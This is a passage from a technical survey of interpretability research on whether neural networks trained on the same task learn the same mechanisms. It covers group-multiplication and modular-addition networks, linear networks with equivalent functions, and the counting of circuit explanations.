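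Because of these differences, Chughtai and colleagues accepted only the weak form of universality. They had expected networks to prefer irreps with fewer dimensions, but this was only roughly true. Networks learned the sign-standard irrep less often than the standard irrep, although both are four-dimensional and the sign-standard irrep achieves a lower loss with weights of the same total size. The explanation for this preference came from a dispute about what the neurons compute.

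### Matrices or cosets?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$, the permutations of six objects. They found a different algorithm, based on cosets. The simplest cosets here are sets of permutations that send a given object to the same place, such as the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that send object 1 to place 5.

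A neuron can test whether the combined permutation sends object 1 to place 5. The permutation that acts first sends object 1 to some place $j$, so the second must send whatever is at $j$ to place 5. The five possible values of $j$ are assigned the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The second permutation's embedding contributes the number for the place that it sends to 5, and the first permutation's embedding contributes minus the number for the place where it sends object 1. These contributions cancel exactly when the two places are the same, and so exactly when the combined permutation sends object 1 to place 5.

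A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative sums too, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. When either neuron is active, the output layer lowers the logit of every permutation that sends object 1 to place 5, relative to the others. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of object and place. The correct permutation is the only one whose logit none of the tests lowers in this way.

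Both accounts predict higher logits for answers that agree with $ab$ about more objects, so it is hard to tell them apart from logits alone. Stander and colleagues prove that the number of cosets two permutations share correlates with the traces that Chughtai and colleagues measured. But they found no evidence that the networks store or multiply irrep matrices, except for the sign irrep. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what a pair computed before. Accuracy remained perfect and the average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The coset account explains this improvement, and they argue that the matrix account does not.

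Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, show how the same neurons can fit both descriptions. The standard irrep of $S_5$ acts on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors $b_1, \dots, b_5$, and every matrix $\rho(x)$ simply permutes these vectors. A neuron's input from the permutation $x$ has the form

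$$b_i^\top\rho(x)\,a,$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector. This is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(x)$, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. But because $\rho(x)$ only permutes the five vectors, the input can take only the five values $b_j\cdot a$. It is therefore constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. The five vectors add up to zero, so the five values must too, as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 do. The coset account alone gives no reason for this.

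A complete circuit of this kind needs one neuron for every pair of vectors, or 25 for the standard irrep. In the sign-standard irrep, odd permutations also reverse the vectors, so the set must include each vector's opposite. That makes ten vectors and 100 neurons, most of the 128 available. The smaller an irrep's smallest set of vectors, the more often the 50 networks learned it. The number of neurons a circuit needs therefore seems to predict the preference better than the irrep's dimension does.

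Wu and colleagues tested their account by writing a program that reads a network's weights and a proposed explanation, then calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is incomplete, the guaranteed accuracy is lower but still correct. Of 100 networks trained on $S_5$, 45 had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%, and about half had a guarantee of 0%. A similar program based on the coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, although Wu and colleagues caution that their translation of that account into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

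Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks the vector $a$ differed from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the required pairs were missing. Yet the neurons in all the networks examined fit the two older descriptions. So networks trained from different seeds can all have neurons that use irreps and cosets, but combine those neurons differently.

### The clock and the pizza

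Modular addition produced a similar dispute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and identified two algorithms. The clock is the algorithm described above, which adds the two angles. The pizza averages the two points instead:

$$\frac{(\cos wa, \sin wa) + (\cos wb, \sin wb)}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

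The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a + b$. Later steps double its angle to recover the answer. The logits are approximately

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The clock algorithm must multiply quantities that depend on $a$ by quantities that depend on $b$. The pizza algorithm needs only sums and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. For example, $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

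The extra factor in the pizza network's logits also makes it behave differently from a clock network. The pairs (0, 0), (3, 4), (1, 6) and (2, 5) all sum to 0 modulo 7. With $k = 1$, a clock network gives them the same final embedding, while a pizza network puts them on the same ray at distances proportional to 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. The pizza network's output is therefore least confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

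Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a transformer with constant attention, which gives both inputs equal weight. When they kept only one circle of its embeddings, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. In a transformer with ordinary attention, they found the clock algorithm. Gradient symmetricity, the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings, was 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the one with ordinary attention.

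They then mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks near the boundary may use a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. Small changes to the training settings or the initial weights could change the algorithm, even though all these networks reached perfect accuracy on unseen examples.

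Networks may learn solutions other than clocks and pizzas. Among one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' criterion. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The other embeddings sometimes formed lines or three-dimensional curves. However, a network can fail the criterion and still use Fourier features, because the criterion requires each of the first four principal components to match a single frequency, and principal component analysis can mix two circles that have equal variance.

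### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the two cosets share only one number below 91.

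A prime modulus can't be split in this way, but each frequency still narrows down the possible answers. In the modulo 7 table, frequency 1 gives positive logits only to 2, 3 and 4, and frequency 2 only to 0, 3 and 6. Only 3 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. Their members are neighbours on the circle for one frequency but may be far apart in counting order.

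The theory also explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound implying that, modulo 59, five random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of making the correct answer's logit exceed every other logit by more than a tenth of its own value. The number of frequencies required grows logarithmically with the modulus, as did the number in the networks they trained. They also fitted sine waves to the neurons of MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Replacing the neurons with these fits preserved accuracy across many training settings, although later transformer layers needed a more complicated formula.

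This is good evidence for weak universality in modular addition. But the shared algorithm doesn't specify which frequencies a network uses or how the network combines $a$ with $b$, so networks that implement it can still differ in the ways that made strong universality fail. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will unify networks trained on all groups, but their experiments cover only modular addition.

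A December 2025 paper makes a stronger claim about the hidden layers. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that networks with constant and ordinary attention learn nearly the same representations. They start from the finding that, before the ReLU, a first-layer neuron with frequency $k$ computes approximately

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \psi).$$

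Suppose the two phases are equal in every neuron. The expression then becomes

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi,$$

so the same two numbers determine the inputs to all the neurons with that frequency. These numbers are the sum of the two embeddings, as in the pizza, and over all pairs of inputs they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, four numbers are needed, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

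Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each model, and classified the shape of each layer by counting its holes. With either kind of attention, the first layer usually formed a disc and later layers formed a disc or a circle. MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus first and then went straight to a circle. Since the disc is a linear projection of the torus, they see all these networks as forming different sequences of shapes from the same family. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

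Their results show that networks with ordinary attention differ less from pizzas in the first layer than Zhong and colleagues had supposed. How similar the two kinds of network are depends on the measurement. The distance between them, which is zero for identical distributions, was below 0.04 for the positions where first-layer neurons respond most strongly, but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which reflects the whole network. They also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a term that depends directly on $a + b$, as in a clock.

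Counting holes is also a coarse test. Frequencies 1 and 2 both arrange the seven possible sums in a circle, but in different orders, and the count is the same. Whether two networks agree therefore depends on what we compare:

| | Clocks with $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ | Clock and pizza with $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer on every input | Same | Same |
| Narrows the answer to approximate cosets | Same | Same |
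| How it combines $a$ and $b$ | Same | Different |
| Frequency | Different | Same |
| Probabilities of wrong answers | Different | Different |

By the first two rows, all three networks are alike. By the last row, no two of them are.

### Which frequencies can a seed prefer?

Some of this variation follows from the symmetry of the task. If we double every number modulo 7, correct sums stay correct. For example, 1 + 3 = 4 becomes 2 + 6 = 1. Doubling also converts one frequency into another, because

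$$\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 2(a+b-c)}{7} = \cos\frac{2\pi(2a+2b-2c)}{7}.$$

A network with frequency 2 is thus a network with frequency 1 whose numbers have been relabelled. Neither the random initial embeddings nor the random choice of training examples favours any number, so training must produce the two frequencies equally often. For any prime modulus, some multiplication turns any frequency into any other, so all of them are equally likely. We could predict a seed's frequencies only by looking at its initial weights or its training examples. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the initial weights may already contain the beginnings of the features that the trained network uses.

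This argument doesn't apply when no renaming connects the options. Modulo 66, for example, no multiplication turns a frequency that shares a factor with 66 into one that doesn't. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained on this modulus preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets. Similarly, no renaming of the permutations in $S_5$ exchanges the standard and sign-standard irreps, so networks can prefer the standard one.

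The architecture can also determine whether the learned frequencies vary between seeds. McCracken and colleagues report that MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every available frequency. With trainable embeddings or more layers, networks learn only a handful, and chance differences between seeds can determine which ones.

### The variation reaches the final embedding

Two networks that always give the right answer can still differ in these ways at the last layer, because the output-layer theorem doesn't apply to them. The modulo 7 networks with frequencies 1 and 2 show why it doesn't.

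Both networks have two-dimensional final embeddings and seven unembeddings whose differences span the plane, so both satisfy the diversity condition. With $s = 20$, both give the right answer a probability of 0.9989 on every input, but they divide the rest differently. When the right answer is 3, the first network gives nearly all of the remaining probability to 2 and 4, and the second gives nearly all of it to 0 and 6. The KL divergence between them is about 0.018 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At $s = 40$ it falls to about 0.00002, but each network ranks the wrong answers in the same order as it did at $s = 20$.

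The final embeddings are as different as before. In the first network, the embeddings for the sums 1 and 6 add up to 1.25 times the embedding for the sum 0. Any linear map would preserve this relation, but in the second network the embeddings for 1 and 6 add up to −0.45 times the embedding for 0. So no linear map takes one network's embeddings to the other's. The best linear prediction explains none of the variance, because cosines and sines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the seven sums.

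This is an example of the general result that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar embeddings. The networks are not distribution-equivalent at any finite $s$, so they can differ without contradicting the theorem.

Two trained networks that each use several frequencies can match in part. If two clock networks share a frequency, the circles for that frequency in their final embeddings are linearly related, while circles for different frequencies are not. There are 29 frequencies modulo 59, all equally likely, so two seeds that each use five of them would share only 0.86 frequencies on average.

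## Can networks with the same behaviour use different mechanisms?

Clock and pizza networks give the same answer to every sum, but they assign different probabilities to the wrong answers. Their behaviour therefore counts as the same only if we compare their answers and ignore those probabilities.

### Three grades of equal behaviour

| Grade | What matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
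| Same answers | The top answer on every test input | Probabilities, answers on other inputs, hidden layers |
| Same probabilities | The probability of every output on every test input | Answers on other inputs, hidden layers |
| Same function | Every output on every possible input | Hidden layers |

Klabunde and colleagues call a classifier's top answers hard predictions and its probabilities soft predictions. Matching hard predictions is the weaker form of agreement, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee even that. Two classifiers that are each right on 84% of a test set could disagree on as much as 32% of it.

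If two networks produce the same output probabilities on a dataset and the diversity condition holds, their final embeddings on that dataset are linearly related. Their outputs can still differ on new inputs, as those of the XOR networks do between the four training points. If the networks compute the same function, their outputs match on every input, so we can find any difference in mechanism only by examining their internal computations.

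Two networks can output the largest of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ by different steps. The left-first network computes $\max(a,b)$ and then compares it with $c$. The right-first network computes $\max(b,c)$ and then compares it with $a$. ReLU layers can compute each maximum, because $\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{relu}(a-b)$.

The two networks give the same output for every input, but after one comparison the left-first network holds $(\max(a,b),\ c)$ and the right-first network holds $(a,\ \max(b,c))$. As with the XOR networks, no function maps either layer to the other, because each layer merges inputs that the other keeps distinct. The left-first layer merges (1, 2, 0) with (2, 1, 0), and the right-first layer merges (0, 1, 2) with (0, 2, 1).

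### All the weights behind one linear map

Single examples don't show how different the hidden layers of two equivalent networks can be. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answered this completely for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity:

$$h = W_1x, \qquad \hat y = W_2h$$

The hidden layer doesn't extend what such a network can compute, but it does create a choice of hidden vectors. Suppose the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower, and we train the network to minimise squared error. Every local minimum is then a global one, and the optimal weights are all those that satisfy

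$$W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx} = \Sigma_{yx},$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the training data and $\Sigma_{yx}$ is the average of $yx^\top$. This equation constrains only the product $W_2W_1$, and only for input directions that occur in training.

Part of the freedom is the familiar trade in which we multiply $W_1$ by an invertible matrix and $W_2$ by its inverse. To find the rest, Braun and colleagues divide the input space into directions that affect the correct output, directions that vary in the data without affecting it, and directions that never occur. Let $P_i$ and $P_u$ be the projections onto the irrelevant and the unobserved directions, and let $USV^\top$ be the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map from inputs to outputs. Then every optimal solution has the form

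$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^\top + \Gamma_1P_i + \Gamma_2P_u$$
$$W_2 = U\sqrt{S}\,Q^+ + \Psi + \Gamma_3(I - HH^+).$$

The terms with $Q$ perform the task. $V^\top$ picks out the relevant directions, $Q$ maps them into the hidden layer, and $Q^+$ (its pseudo-inverse) retrieves them for the output. $Q$ can be any matrix with independent columns. The terms with $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ add irrelevant and unobserved directions to the hidden layer, and $\Psi$ cancels any interference from the irrelevant ones. The last term, where $H$ is the matrix of hidden vectors for the training data, reads from hidden directions that no training input reaches. $\Gamma_2$ and $\Gamma_3$ are arbitrary, and $\Gamma_1$ only has to make the cancellation possible.

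Two networks, one compact and one mixed, solve the same small task. The inputs are four pictures, coded as (1, 0, 0, 0) for a cat, (0, 1, 0, 0) for a dog and so on. The output should be 2 for animals and −2 for vehicles. The compact network has output weights (2, 0), and the mixed network has (2, −2).

| Picture | Compact network's hidden layer | Mixed network's hidden layer | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
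| Cat | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 2 |
| Ship | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | −2 |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) | −2 |

In both networks $W_2W_1$ is (2, 2, −2, −2), so they give the same output for any four input numbers. The mixed network adds an irrelevant signal to both hidden units, +1 for the cat and the ship and −1 for the dog and the truck. Its output weight of −2 is the $\Psi$ term, which subtracts the signal back out.

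The two networks' similarity matrices are almost as different as they could be. In the compact network, the cat's hidden vector has an inner product of 1 with the dog's and −1 with the ship's. In the mixed network these values are swapped, so the cat's vector resembles the ship's and not the dog's.

### Which similarity matrices are possible?

Braun and colleagues derive a formula for every similarity matrix $H^\top H$ that an optimal network can have. It amounts to requiring that the hidden vectors be a linear function of the inputs and that the best-fitting outputs be a linear function of the hidden vectors. If the training inputs are linearly independent and there are at least as many hidden units as inputs, any linearly independent set of hidden vectors meets both requirements.

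They illustrate this with 16 items, such as a pea, that the network must place in a hierarchy of categories (alive, a plant, a vegetable). They found optimal weights for which the table of hidden activations forms a picture of an elephant. The similarity matrix of those activations has plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the hierarchy.

Asking for agreement on every input, and not just on the training data, doesn't reduce this freedom. The solutions that minimise the size of $W_2W_1$ all compute the same function everywhere, yet their hidden layers can vary on the training data exactly as much as those of all the other solutions. What does reduce the freedom is keeping the weights or the activations small:

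| Type of solution | What it minimises | Hidden similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Only the training error | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | The size of the hidden activations plus that of $W_2$ | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | The size of $W_1$ plus that of $W_2$ | Unique |

Size here means the sum of squared entries, and every type also has the lowest possible training error. In the last two types, the hidden layer is unique up to rotations and reflections, but the two unique matrices can differ. In the hierarchy task, the minimum-representation-norm matrix shows the hierarchy, while the minimum-weight-norm matrix mixes it with the similarities between the inputs. The two matrices are the same for the four pictures, and the compact network is an example of both types.

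This affects the similarity scores that researchers use to compare hidden layers. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among the solutions of each type and predicted one network's hidden layer from another's by linear regression. Scores were slightly higher on average for two networks computing the same function than for two computing different functions, but the type of solution affected the scores much more.

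### Noise, generalisation and the choice of solution

Braun and colleagues then asked whether a practical advantage would favour the solutions with unique similarity matrices. Noise in the inputs doesn't. If each input number has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss rises by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|W_2W_1\|^2,$$

which depends only on the product of the weights. All least-squares solutions are equally good by this measure, including the one with the elephant. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean squared error of both the compact and the mixed network is 0.16.

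Among the solutions that are optimal on one dataset, those with the lowest error on a second dataset again share only a condition on $W_2W_1$. We therefore can't tell from a network's hidden vectors on the training data how well it will do on new data.

Noise in the weights gives a different result. An error in $W_2$ has a larger effect when the hidden activations are large, and an error in $W_1$ has a larger effect when $W_2$ is large. When the noise in each layer is scaled to the size of the data and the output, the part of the expected loss that depends on the solution is proportional to

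$$\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2,$$

where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs. Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this. It is 8 for the compact network and 20 for the mixed one. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the first layer's weights and 0.1 to the output weights, their mean squared errors are about 0.020 and 0.050.

Nonlinear networks allow similar changes. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants when plotted. The network still predicted the same label for every training image, which is the lowest of the three grades of matching behaviour.

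For a stricter comparison, they used changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding unused neurons, or duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights. These changes also made the similarity matrix uninformative about the task. Over eight training runs, the altered networks were as accurate as the originals when the weights had no added noise. As the noise increased, the networks with rescaled, unused or duplicated neurons lost accuracy faster.

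The elephants had to be built in deliberately. The analysis covers all solutions, however a network reaches them, so it doesn't predict which ones training will find.

### Equal accuracy and different generalisation

Ordinary training can also produce networks that perform similarly on a test set but behave differently on other inputs. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a new output layer and the order of the training examples. All of them were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same dataset.

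McCoy and colleagues then tested sentences on which a simple shortcut fails. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. On pairs like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

The copies computed different functions, but they may not have used different mechanisms. They could all have combined the same two cues (shared words and word order) with different weights. The 100 copies also matched only in overall accuracy, so they may have disagreed on many of the ordinary examples too.

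In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana and colleagues looked for differences in mechanism by comparing networks' weights. They defined two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unchanged. For example, replacing the sea behind a boat affects a classifier that relies on the background, but not one that relies on the boat's shape. They measured the loss along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's, and concluded that the networks are mechanistically dissimilar if the loss rises along this line however the neurons are reordered. They also found that fine-tuning an image classifier on new data often failed to remove its reliance on a misleading cue.

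Juneja and colleagues reported a related pattern in fine-tuned BERT models in 2022. The models fell into clusters. Loss was low along straight lines between the weights of models in the same cluster, and high between clusters. Models in one cluster behaved as if they ignored word order on unfamiliar sentences, while those in another used simple syntactic rules.

Lubana and colleagues define mechanistic similarity only in terms of inputs and outputs. Two networks that compute the same function have the same invariances, so they count as mechanistically similar whatever happens inside them. This includes the left-first and right-first networks.

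### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour. Running a network on every position produces a picture. Each hidden neuron's activations at those positions also form a picture, so we can look at the hidden layers directly.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which of 15 candidates should have offspring. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the chosen networks and gradually added neurons and connections to them. Kumar and colleagues took three of these networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each as a layered network that performs exactly the same computation. For each picture, they then took a network of the same shape with random weights and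 trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture at 256 × 256 resolution. The trained networks' pictures look the same as the originals.

The hidden neurons look very different. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The neurons produce only 24 distinct patterns, some of which correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output is symmetric, and many neurons produce irregular, fine-grained patterns that cancel out by the output layer.

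Changing a single weight also has different effects in the two kinds of network. In the evolved networks, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another swings the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples to show both methods at their best, and released all the others.

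They call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be treated as a single regularity, such as the two halves of a symmetric face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. The opposite is a unified factored representation. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, and that this may limit how well large models generalise and learn.

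The skull networks nearly reach the second grade, since their outputs are almost equal at 65,536 pixels, but they may differ between or beyond those pixels. The comparison also covers only three pictures, all originally drawn by evolved networks, so a tidy solution was known to exist for each.

Two studies suggest that gradient descent isn't the whole cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, in which evolving networks towards a fixed target picture produced larger ones than Picbreeder's visitors had found for the same picture. Do, Shah and colleagues (*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, 2026) kept an evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Many of the resulting hidden patterns were symmetric.

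Do and colleagues also started with an ordinary dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. They measured the share of weights that one can change slightly while an image model still recognises the object. A weight that hardly affects the picture also passes this test, so a high score doesn't always mean that the weights control something meaningful. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three other methods scored zero. The score was highest at a particular depth, which varied between pictures, and fell sharply on either side of it.

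Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent but changed the loss. While one network learned to draw the butterfly, they trained a second to compress the first's hidden activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. The first network drew nearly the same butterfly as a normally trained network, but its hidden patterns were more regular. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures. It reports a skull network somewhere in between. Changing the network's weights mostly left a recognisable skull, but no single weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes.

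So the same picture is compatible with several kinds of hidden layer, and the training procedure affects which one we get. It is much less clear whether this carries over to language models. Kumar and colleagues' evidence is that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, in three attempts at each. This suggests one model may handle the same task differently in different contexts, but it doesn't compare two models with the same behaviour. GPT-4 made no such mistake, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from its correct answers whether it has a single procedure for adding or several that all work. The 2026 follow-ups use small picture networks and, in Sheppard and colleagues' case, a transformer that learns modular division.

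### Is the difference only a change of coordinates?

A layer can look disorganised because we are viewing it along the wrong axes. Kumar and colleagues tested this for the trained skull network by replacing each layer's neurons with its principal components. The patterns became slightly more orderly but still looked nothing like those of the evolved network. The researchers also changed both networks' weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how a layer's axes are rotated. The evolved network still produced recognisable variations of the skull, and the trained one still produced distortions.

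This is good evidence against a hidden rotation, but it doesn't rule out more general linear maps, because stretching a layer changes which directions random steps mostly go in.

Which maps count as changes of coordinates is partly a choice. Almudévar and Ortega show that two representations can look different to an observer limited to simple maps and identical to one with more flexible maps. If we allowed every invertible map, any layer that keeps all the information about the input would count as the input in other coordinates, and we would miss most of the computation. A reasonable limit is to allow only maps that the neighbouring layers can absorb into their weights without extra computation.

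An apparent difference in mechanism can come from the choice of axes for the hidden layer. If we set the mixed network's second hidden unit to zero, its outputs for the four pictures change from 2, 2, −2 and −2 to 4, 0, 0 and −4. Doing the same to the compact network changes nothing. However, we can rewrite the mixed network's hidden layer as $(h_1 - h_2,\ h_2)$ and its output weights as (2, 0). One unit then carries the compact network's signal, and the other carries a signal that doesn't affect the output.

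The remaining difference is that the mixed network's hidden layer distinguishes the cat from the dog and the compact network's doesn't. No invertible change of coordinates can remove this difference, because an invertible map never merges two vectors or splits one. But the output doesn't use the distinction, so the networks differ in what their hidden layers contain, not in how they compute the answer. Braun and colleagues' result therefore separates function from representation more clearly than from mechanism.

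*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the skull networks in similar terms. Many representations are equivalent if they only have to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, but fewer are if they also have to respond in the same way to interventions. Fractured representations can match others on outputs while responding differently to interventions.

### Tests for a real difference

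The easiest test is to run the networks on new inputs, and this was enough to separate the BERT models. If their outputs differ, the networks compute different functions, but they may still use the same mechanism with different settings. The test can't detect any difference between networks that compute the same function.

Networks with the same behaviour can respond differently to further training. Lehman and Stanley (*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026) built a network by hand that computes $|x|$ as $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, and trained others of the same size on examples. They then fine-tuned all of them on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built network forgot much less, but only when the slope changed in about five small steps. It had no advantage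 when the new target was a sawtooth.

Lehman and Stanley, who worked on the original skull comparison, repeated this with the picture networks by fine-tuning them on one part of the image, such as the mouth. The evolved networks preserved the rest of the picture better, except when the new target was an arbitrary X on one side of the skull.

Most of these targets came from changing a weight in the evolved network, which might have given that network an unfair advantage. The evolved network also did better on two skull targets made with an image-editing model, although some other targets worked less well. When Lehman and Stanley added spare neurons to the evolved networks without changing the pictures the networks produced, the networks forgot more. Networks that start out producing the same picture can therefore respond differently to the same training.

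Further training isn't independent of coordinates, though. Consider

$$f(x) = k\,\bigl(a\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + b\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)\bigr)$$

with all three weights equal to 1, so that $f(x) = |x|$. We train the weights on positive inputs, in very small steps, until the slope there is 0.25. This reduces $k$ and $a$ equally, to 0.5 each, and the slope for negative inputs falls in size from 1 to 0.5. Now start with $k = 2$ and $a = b = 0.5$ instead. The function is the same, and so is the hidden value in the brackets, apart from its scale. But training now reduces mostly $a$, and the slope for negative inputs falls only to 0.97. A difference in forgetting is therefore evidence of different mechanisms only if it persists after we put the networks' weights on a comparable scale.

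The most direct test is a matched intervention. We choose an intermediate quantity that we think one network computes, replace it with its value from another input, and check whether any intervention in the other network has the same effect. Replacing a whole layer cannot distinguish the mechanisms, because both networks then give the answer to the other input.

In the left-first network, we can replace $\max(a,b)$ with 0, its value for the input (0, 0, 0), and leave $c$ alone. This changes the output from 9 to 2 for the input (9, 1, 2), and from 9 to 1 for the input (9, 2, 1). The right-first network's hidden layer is (9, 2) for both inputs, so no single intervention on that layer can produce 2 for one input and 1 for the other, whatever coordinates we use. The two networks therefore have different mechanisms at this level of detail, even though they give the same output for every input.

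Researchers have only partly applied this kind of test to separately trained transformers. McCann's bracket networks made nearly the same predictions but responded differently when he disabled corresponding components. But he didn't first identify a quantity that both networks compute, so the same steps might have been divided up differently among the components. Larger language models trained from different seeds already differ in their predictions, so a difference under intervention could reflect that.

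The left-first and right-first networks have the same mechanism if we describe it more coarsely, as comparing two of the numbers and then comparing the winner with the third. To compare the mechanisms of two trained networks, we therefore need a description of each, and a single network may fit more than one description.

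## Does one network have only one correct circuit explanation?

A single network can contain several circuits that pass the usual tests, so finding different circuits in two networks doesn't by itself show that their mechanisms differ.

Suppose we combine the XOR networks A and B into one larger network by placing their hidden units side by side and adding their outputs, and we count any total above 0.5 as a 1. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the totals are 0, 2, 2 and 0. If we delete either network's hidden units, the totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the answers are still correct. The larger network therefore contains two valid circuits, each with two hidden units, that solve the task in different ways. If one researcher found the first circuit and another found the second in an identical copy, they could wrongly conclude that the copies use different mechanisms.

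### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how common it is for a network to have more than one circuit explanation. They trained networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers to compute logic gates such as XOR, then enumerated the possible explanations. Each explanation had to state which logic gates the network combines and which neurons compute them. They tested two strategies for finding these explanations.

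The first strategy starts with the circuit. Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network and kept every subnetwork that still gave the right answers on its own. They then tried to assign a logic gate to each remaining neuron by labelling some of its activations 0 and the others 1. An assignment is valid if applying each neuron's gate to the labels of its inputs always gives that neuron's label.

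The second strategy is to start with an algorithm, such as the formula "A or B, but not both" for XOR, and look for neurons that hold each intermediate value, such as "A or B". To test a candidate, researchers replace values in the neurons and the corresponding values in the formula with those from another input, then compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues required an IIA of 100%.

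Neither strategy gave a unique answer. In an XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, 85 circuits worked perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 valid gate assignments, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. The second strategy was tested with only two formulas on this network. Both passed, and the gates could be placed in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. The first strategy skipped the largest circuits, so its true counts are higher. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement under the second strategy, and none had exactly one explanation under the first.

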